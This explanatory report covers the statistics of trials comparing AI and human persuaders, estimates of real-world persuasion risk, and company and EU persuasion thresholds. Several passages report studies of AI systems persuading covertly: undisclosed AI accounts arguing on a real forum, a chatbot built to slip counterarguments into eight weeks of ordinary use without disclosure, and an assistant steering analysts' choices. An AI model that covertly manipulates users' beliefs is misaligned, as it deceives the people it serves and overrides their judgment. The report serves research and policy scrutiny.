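Here β is the effect of the type of opponent, which the regression assumes is the same at every cut-off. For GPT-4 with personal data, β was about 0.594, so this opponent multiplied the odds by e^0.594 = 1.81, an increase of 81%.

What that means in people depends on how many would have ended above the cut-off anyway.

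| Share above the cut-off with a human opponent | Share with GPT-4 and personal data | Difference (pp) | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 | 1.68 |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 | 1.29 |
| 80% | 87.9% | 7.9 | 1.10 |

The number of people persuaded does not rise by 81% in any of these cases, but the web article *ai outsmarts humans in debates* reports that GPT-4's personalised arguments swayed opinions "81% more effectively than humans".

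Salvi and colleagues put the result more intuitively: when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure comes from 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812), and 50% would mean no difference. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* leaves out the important condition about ties and says GPT-4 won 64% of the time.

Ties are common on a five-point scale. Suppose the five final ratings were equally common among people who debated a human. With odds 1.81 times as high, a person who debated GPT-4 would end with the higher rating in 49% of random pairs, the same rating in 20% and the lower one in 31%. (Leaving out the ties gives 62%, slightly below 64.4%, because the formula is exact only for outcomes with two categories.)

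The difference in average ratings is easier to follow. In a simpler linear analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than humans did (0.12 to 0.60). In the 2024 version, people moved an average of 0.22 points away from a human opponent's side and 0.14 points towards GPT-4's side when it had personal data. The team suspects that arguing for their own assigned side had partly persuaded people of it. Because one average is negative, a ratio of the two would be meaningless, so GPT-4's advantage can be reported as 0.36 points but not sensibly as a percentage.

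An odds ratio is a reasonable way to analyse an ordinal or yes-or-no outcome. The report should give the share of people in each category beside it, so that readers can work out the difference themselves.

### Claiming a tie

In the Hackenburg trial, the AI with restricted speed and message length differed from the coached debaters by 0.0 pp (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6, p = 0.96). The p-value doesn't establish that the two were equally persuasive, because a trial with 20 people could easily produce a p-value just as high even if they weren't.

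An equivalence test can support a claim that the AI and the human baseline are equally persuasive to within a margin, the largest difference in either direction that the team would consider unimportant. It combines two tests, which check whether the true difference is above the lower limit of the margin and below the upper limit. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely between those limits.

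For the restricted AI, the standard error is about 1.65 ÷ 1.96 = 0.84, so the 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.3 pp. The AI and the debaters would count as equivalent with a margin of 2 pp but not with a margin of 1 pp. A margin of 2 pp seems defensible because it is about half of the unrestricted AI's 4.1 pp lead, but a margin chosen after seeing the interval gives only weak evidence of equivalence. For 90% power to establish equivalence within 1 pp, the trial would have needed nearly eight times as many conversations in the restricted-AI and debater arms.

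The "on par" result in the GPT-4 debates is much weaker. Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without personal data that way because its lead over humans was not significant (p = 0.30). But the interval runs from 16% lower odds to 77% higher. If half of the people facing a human ended above some cut-off, this range implies that between 46% and 64% of those facing GPT-4 would too. The data are therefore compatible with a clear advantage for GPT-4, a small disadvantage or a tie.

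### Many comparisons

If a trial makes 20 independent comparisons and no true differences exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Hackenburg and colleagues did not correct for this in their main results and treated each preregistered comparison as a separate question.

That choice hardly matters for the AI's leads over humans, which are too large for a correction to remove. The strictest common method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.25% and the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.02. The AI's 4.6 pp lead over the elite debaters would then have an interval of about 2.3 to 6.9 pp instead of 3.1 to 6.1 pp.

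Correction is more important when a team tests many possibilities. When the same team tested whether 14 characteristics of persuadees changed the AI's lead, it used the *Benjamini–Hochberg method*, which limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/14, the second with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, and accepts that finding and all those with smaller p-values. Two characteristics passed, both with p-values below 0.001.

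Hackenburg and colleagues compared each of 318 human persuaders with the AI to see whether any individual could beat it. As a check, they estimated each persuader's effect without pulling it towards the class average, and three people were then ahead of the AI at the 5% level. They point out that chance alone would produce about 16, but that figure assumes that every persuader truly equals the AI. If most are well behind, chance should produce far fewer apparent winners, so finding only three is weaker evidence of luck than the comparison with 16 suggests. The p-values are better evidence that the three may have been lucky, because the smallest was 0.010 and a Bonferroni correction for 318 people would require one below 0.00016.

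*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving exact p-values and describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant. Correcting the p-value in the GPT-4 trial from 0.04 to 0.07 reversed a headline claim because the result no longer counted as significant. Under the recommended approach, the correction would have slightly weakened a suggestive result.

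### Which AI conversations to subtract from

The elite debaters' effect was 4.6 percentage points (pp) smaller than the AI's in the pooled analysis (3.1 to 6.1), but 6.0 pp smaller (4.6 to 7.4) in the paired comparison with the AI tested alongside them in the first experiment. Pooling made the gap look smaller because it averaged the AI's effect across all three attitude experiments. The average was 12.9 pp, but the AI's effect in the first experiment must have been about 14.3 pp, which is the debaters' effect of 8.3 pp plus the paired difference of 6.0 pp.

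Pooling probably has the opposite effect for the canvassers, who took part only in the third experiment. The AI averaged 13.9 pp in the first two experiments and 12.9 pp across all three, which suggests that it averaged less than 12.9 pp in the third. If so, the canvassers trailed the AI in that experiment by less than the pooled 5.9 pp. The team reports that its conclusions hold when the analysis allows for differences between the experiments, so the AI's advantage isn't in doubt. But the pooled gaps could rank the debaters and canvassers differently from the same-experiment gaps.

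A team that pools its experiments should therefore publish both figures and state, before collecting data, which is the main one. Otherwise it can choose the larger or smaller lead after seeing both.

### Sharing the data, and the case for withholding transcripts

Publishing data and code lets others catch errors like the one in the GPT-4 trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that, in fields that require data and code sharing, about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors. It also cites a large project in which independent analysts reanalysed published data and reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. The plain difference in means is therefore worth publishing beside the regression result, so that readers can see how much depends on the analyst's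 choices.

Transcripts are harder to publish. Salvi and colleagues published all their debates. Hackenburg and colleagues released their ratings, code and measures calculated from the conversations, but only 24 example transcripts. They withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy because the conversations often contain personal data, and because transcripts labelled with how much each person's opinion changed could help someone train a more persuasive model.

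It is reasonable to worry that published conversations could be used to train persuasive models. Building the reward model in the 2025 political experiments took tens of thousands of recorded conversations, and the Hackenburg trial has nearly 19,000, many of them with the most persuasive systems yet tested. Publishing the trial's conversations would save a propagandist much of the cost of collecting such data.

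Without the conversation transcripts, outsiders can rerun the regression, but they can't check the count of factual claims on which the explanation of the AI's lead depends. They also can't look for signs that human persuaders secretly used a chatbot, or review the decisions of the GPT-4 screener that excluded people for not engaging with the conversation.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise for sensitive details in reports on dangerous capabilities. The developer leaves the details out of the public version, shows them to an independent third party, and publishes that party's statement. For persuasion trials, a university team with no role in the study could examine the transcripts on a secure computer and report whether the claim counts are accurate and the exclusions justified. The UK AI Security Institute would be an obvious choice for many trials, but not for this trial, because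 it funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

Releasing transcripts without the ratings would withhold the labels that make them most useful for training. It wouldn't protect people who mentioned their health or family in a chat, so someone would still have to remove identifying details before the release.

### A reporting checklist

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard for automated tests, but its questions about human baselines also suit persuasion trials. The questions cover who the humans were, how the researchers recruited them and got them to perform well, and how their task differed from the AI's. The checklist below combines these questions with the general guidelines for AI trials and the problems described above.

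| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Which arm the team subtracted from which, and whether both ran in the same study |
| Main result | The difference in original units, with its 95% CI and exact p-value |
| Raw figures | The mean, standard deviation and number of persuadees in each arm |
| Analysis | The full regression formula, the unadjusted difference, and any departure from the preregistration |
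| Human persuaders | Recruitment, pay, preparation, number of people, conversations per person and between-persuader variation |
| Model persuaders | Version, dates, settings, full instructions and refusals |
| Intervals | Whether they use the normal or the t distribution, and how they allow for shared persuaders |
| Ratios | An interval for any ratio, and the underlying percentages for any odds ratio |
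| Multiple tests | How many comparisons the team made, which it planned, and any correction |
| Claims of a tie | The equivalence margin, and when the team chose it |
| Losses | How many people each arm lost at each stage |
| Access | Where to find data and code, what the team withheld and why, and who has checked it |
| Interests | Funding and other support, including free access from the company whose model is on trial |

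Later researchers need the means, standard deviations and numbers of people to combine trials, but these are easy to leave out of a report. When Hölbling and colleagues compared models, they had only five results for the GPT-3 family, four for GPT-4 and three for Claude. They found no significant differences, but the interval for Claude against GPT-4 ran from −0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations, so Claude could still be considerably less persuasive than GPT-4.

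The guidelines also provide a template for stating a result, with slots for the population, the intervention, the effect and its interval, the outcome, the comparison, the period and the limits. Adapted to persuasion and filled in for the elite debaters, it might read:

*Among adults recruited online for text conversations about ten UK policy issues, assignment to a leading AI model instructed to provide information, instead of to one of 56 elite debaters working without AI in the same experiment, increased agreement with the assigned stance by a further 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 4.6 to 7.4) immediately after the conversation; the result does not cover spoken conversation, people who already know the persuader, or humans who have a model to help them.*

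## What a measured difference says about risk outside the trial

The AI's lead of 6.0 percentage points over elite debaters was measured in single conversations with paid participants. A government worried about a referendum, or a campaign thinking of buying a chatbot, needs to know how many votes such conversations could move. The measured lead is one input to that calculation, and some of the other inputs vary far more than it does.

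### From one conversation to a population

A voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, take this two-step account from earlier political science. Trials measure only the second step, because everyone in the persuasion arms receives the message. For the world outside, an analyst has to estimate how many people get as far as a conversation, and what happens to the effect afterwards:

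votes gained = voters contacted × share who reply × share who stay × net effect × share of effect left on polling day × share not cancelled by opponents

The net effect is what a conversation adds to whatever it replaces:

net effect = model's effect − (share of conversations that replace a human one × human effect)

The net effect is the persuasion delta if every conversation with the model replaces one with a canvasser, and the model's whole effect compared with the control if none does. Nobody knows how often AI persuasion replaces human persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions that still need research.

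The 2026 US midterms provide some figures for the first steps. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that about 400 of the 23,000 texts led to a conversation (1.7%). The consulting firm Vector Political had about 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts (1.2%). Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. That figure comes from the vendor, and an hour of texting may include long gaps, but a few of the people who reply seem quite engaged.

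The effect per conversation may also be smaller in an election than in a trial about policy. CBS News describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which chatbots argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential race. When the conversations were about policy, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters by nearly 4 points out of 100, and the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters by 2.3. In the Hackenburg trial, the AI moved people by 12.9 points on issues such as UK policy proposals, where people probably have weaker loyalties.

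### A worked example

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters before a referendum on road pricing (all numbers here are invented). A full conversation with the campaign's AI model raises the chance of a yes vote by 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for a full conversation with a human canvasser. Two percent of the voters reply, and half of those have a full conversation with the model. A fifth of these full conversations replace one the voter would have had with a canvasser. On polling day, 40% of the effect remains, and the other side's messages cancel a quarter of that.

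1. The campaign gets 1,000,000 × 2% × 50% = 10,000 full conversations.
2. The net effect is 12 − (0.2 × 7) = 10.6 pp, which makes 1,060 extra yes voters straight after the conversations.
3. By polling day, 40% of them remain, or 424.
4. After the other side's messages, the campaign has gained 318 votes.

That is 0.03% of the people it texted. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

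| Input | Range | Votes gained | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reply | 1% to 40% | 159 to 6,360 | 40 |
| Share of effect left on polling day | 14% to 100% | 111 to 795 | 7 |
| Share who stay | 20% to 80% | 127 to 509 | 4 |
| Share cancelled by opponents | 75% to 0% | 106 to 424 | 4 |
| Share of conversations that replace a human one | 100% to 0% | 150 to 360 | 2.4 |
| Model's effect per conversation | 8 to 16 pp | 198 to 438 | 2.2 |

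The share of people who reply matters most, partly because it varies so widely. The low end of the range is roughly what campaign texts achieve, and the high end is closer to the situation of a chatbot that people choose to consult. Between 8% and 40% of US adults, depending on the survey, have used AI for information about elections, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) on CITP Blog, which is run by a research centre at Princeton University. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that some online content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

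Reaching people also accounts for most of the cost. If each text costs 2p, the campaign spends £20,000 on texts, or about £63 a vote. At a penny a conversation, the model adds only £100, so even a free model would leave the cost per vote almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues used simulations to estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of exposure, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would be a useful saving for a campaign, but not a dramatic one.

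The example assumes one conversation per voter. Regular users of a chatbot could have hundreds, and the effects might add up, or people might stop listening. It is hard to test by experiment which of these happens. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short partisan article or video could last up to a week, but estimated that detecting a cumulative effect from several exposures would take an unrealistic number of participants.

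### An average over older models

The calculation needs a figure for the model's effect relative to a human's, and a meta-analysis is one possible source. In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues found a near-zero average difference across seven studies, based on 12 comparisons of models with humans. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations.

That average is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Five of the 12 results come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model in the set is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human baselines ranged from other participants in an online debate to foreign propaganda and the vaccination messages of US health authorities. Two results are based only on how effective people thought a message was, which is a poor predictor of whether it changed their minds. Nearly half of the 17,422 participants came from the study by Chen and colleagues.

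The variation between studies is more informative than the average. If the 12 results were equally precise, the published interval and the 76% of variation that reflects real differences imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.11. A new study of the same kind could then be expected to find an effect between about −0.2 and 0.3. If individual results have a standard deviation of 20 points, this range runs from roughly 5 pp in the humans' favour to 6 pp in the model's. The AI's later lead of 4.6 pp over elite debaters would fit inside that range, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

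Hölbling and colleagues found that model, format and topic together accounted for 82% of the variation, with models doing much better against humans in live conversation than in single messages. But this analysis estimates six quantities from 12 results, and it implies that the GPT-3 family did better against humans than the GPT-4 family, by 0.22 standard deviations. The team warns that the analysis may be fitting noise. Adding the studies in order of date moves the average from slightly below zero to slightly above it, which could reflect better models, the shift to live conversation, or both.

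### Why the effect is hard to find outside the laboratory

In the autumn of 2026, several writers asked why such persuasive AI systems seemed to have had so little effect. They mostly accept the trial results but disagree about what follows from them.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most sceptical reading of AI's overall persuasive ability. Linch guesses that this ability lies somewhere between that of the median human and that of the median professional, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch disagrees with Hackenburg and colleagues partly over what counts as persuasion. Linch includes getting attention, building relationships and shaping what a whole society takes for granted. A model could be mediocre at most of these even if it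 beat every canvasser in a 14-minute chat.

Linch also gives contrary evidence that laboratory testing may have understated what a model can do when nothing stops it from lying. OpenAI once had contractors grade arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, and GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the covert experiment on the real forum, AI accounts reached the 98th percentile. However, the two tests measured different things, and the forum's members had invited strangers to argue with them, so the AI accounts didn't have to get their attention first.

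Tadepalli looks for effects in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He adds that the first five influence operations OpenAI reported, in 2024, found almost no real audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* similarly reports that in 2026 three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from their own circles. One of the experts CNA interviewed cautioned that some operations may not have come to light yet.

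This is decent evidence that AI persuasion didn't decide the midterms, but much weaker evidence about how persuasive chatbots are. Most of the money went on advertisements, which can't answer objections, and Republicans might have done worse without them. There were also too few AI conversations to visibly change the results, however persuasive the chatbots were. Even if each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had raised support by 12 percentage points and none of the effect had faded, the total would have been 4,200 votes across all the races the firm worked on.

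Tadepalli could fairly reply that this is his point. Every campaign could buy these systems and had every reason to, but campaigns still couldn't get enough people to listen. Simon (2026), an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, reaches a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, without doubting the models' skill. He calls persuasiveness the easy part and says the hard parts are getting someone's attention and changing a view they already hold. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence, both good and bad, for the foreseeable future.

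Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this. They note that platforms can require users to verify who they are, that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that conversations as long as theirs are hard to reproduce without paying people. Their main worry is about who gains. Companies, parties and states with the most money could get the best systems first and use them in place of the professionals they now employ. If both sides of a contest have the same system, their efforts may roughly cancel, but the developer can still decide which positions the model will argue for. (They also see a hopeful version, in which cheap persuasion helps small charities compete with large ones.)

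### Persuasion by an assistant people already use

People open a developer's chatbot themselves, so the developer doesn't have to text strangers and hope for a reply. This is the best answer to the argument that AI persuasion has low reach, and a field experiment published in late November tested it directly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group was given a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing this. The second was given an ordinary chatbot. The third was given an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

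Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for the covert effect would be at least 0.05 standard deviations, even with a good adjustment for people's starting views, so the effect may be zero. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

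This trial supports Simon and Tadepalli more strongly than the election results do, because it has a control group. It doesn't show why the covert version had so little effect. Economic policy may rarely have come up, or the arguments may have been weaker because the chatbot had to slip them into the conversation.

An effect of one point can also matter if it reaches enough people. In the road-pricing example, a chatbot that moved 40% of a million voters by 1 pp would gain 4,000 votes, more than ten times what the texting campaign gained with an effect of 12 pp. This estimate is generous, since many people who have asked a chatbot about an election do so only occasionally. Still, a small effect per person isn't enough to dismiss the worry about who controls the systems.

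Even a routine product setting can alter the political information people get. Just before the midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. The audit didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed, and a lean towards views people already hold would probably entrench those views more than change them.

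Persuasion may work better when the assistant is helping with the decision itself. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's Claude Code to evaluate an invented farm advice scheme. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and a coin toss decided which option the AI favoured. The analysts chose the AI's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who already had a view dropped it in 60% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

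The effect on the final decision was less clear. When the AI favoured expanding the scheme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. With 25 people in each group, the 18-point gap has an interval of roughly ±27 points. The researchers had also made the AI's preferences stronger than they would normally be, and people probably give up a choice of statistical method more easily than a political belief. Still, influencing 50 officials who all use the same assistant could matter more than texting 50,000 voters who ignore the message, and trials that test persuasion on strangers provide little evidence about such officials.

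### Thresholds at AI companies and in the EU Code of Practice

Google DeepMind tests its models against a formal threshold for harmful manipulation, which King describes as an exploratory "critical capability level". The threshold is part of the framework the company uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company bases these tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on the trials with information cards. In its November 2025 safety report on that model, Google concluded that it had not reached the level. King gives no number of points, or odds ratio, at which the company would act. She also notes that behaviour in the study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

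OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, graded persuasion partly by comparison with people. A model graded "medium" was about as persuasive as typical human writing. The April 2025 version removed persuasion from the categories that can hold up a release. OpenAI now deals with it mainly through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them, and by investigating influence operations.

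Linch recounts that Anthropic compared Claude 3 with human writers in 2024 and found them roughly equally persuasive. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said that nobody yet understood the capability well enough for the company to make commitments. Its usage rules ban influence operations.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. These developers must define measurable levels of risk and say what they will do at each, but they choose the figures themselves.

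None of these policies specifies how large a measured difference in persuasion must be to trigger action. Companies revise such policies often, so anyone relying on one should check the current version.

A trial could easily be designed so that a model falls above or below a single threshold. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that beat humans by 5 pp. In the Hackenburg trial, the AI would exceed that threshold against random laypeople (8.2 pp) and professional canvassers (5.9 pp). Against elite debaters, it would exceed the threshold in the paired comparison (6.0 pp) but not in the pooled one (4.6 pp). It would show no lead when slowed to human speed.

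A usable rule would have to specify the class of human persuader, the outcome, how much effort goes into writing the model's instructions, and whether the estimate or the lower end of its uncertainty interval must cross the threshold. It would also need figures on exposure, such as how many people use the model and how often they ask it about the subject. Outside researchers can measure the difference between the model and the human baseline, but only the developer has the usage records, so a regulator would have to require the developer to share them.
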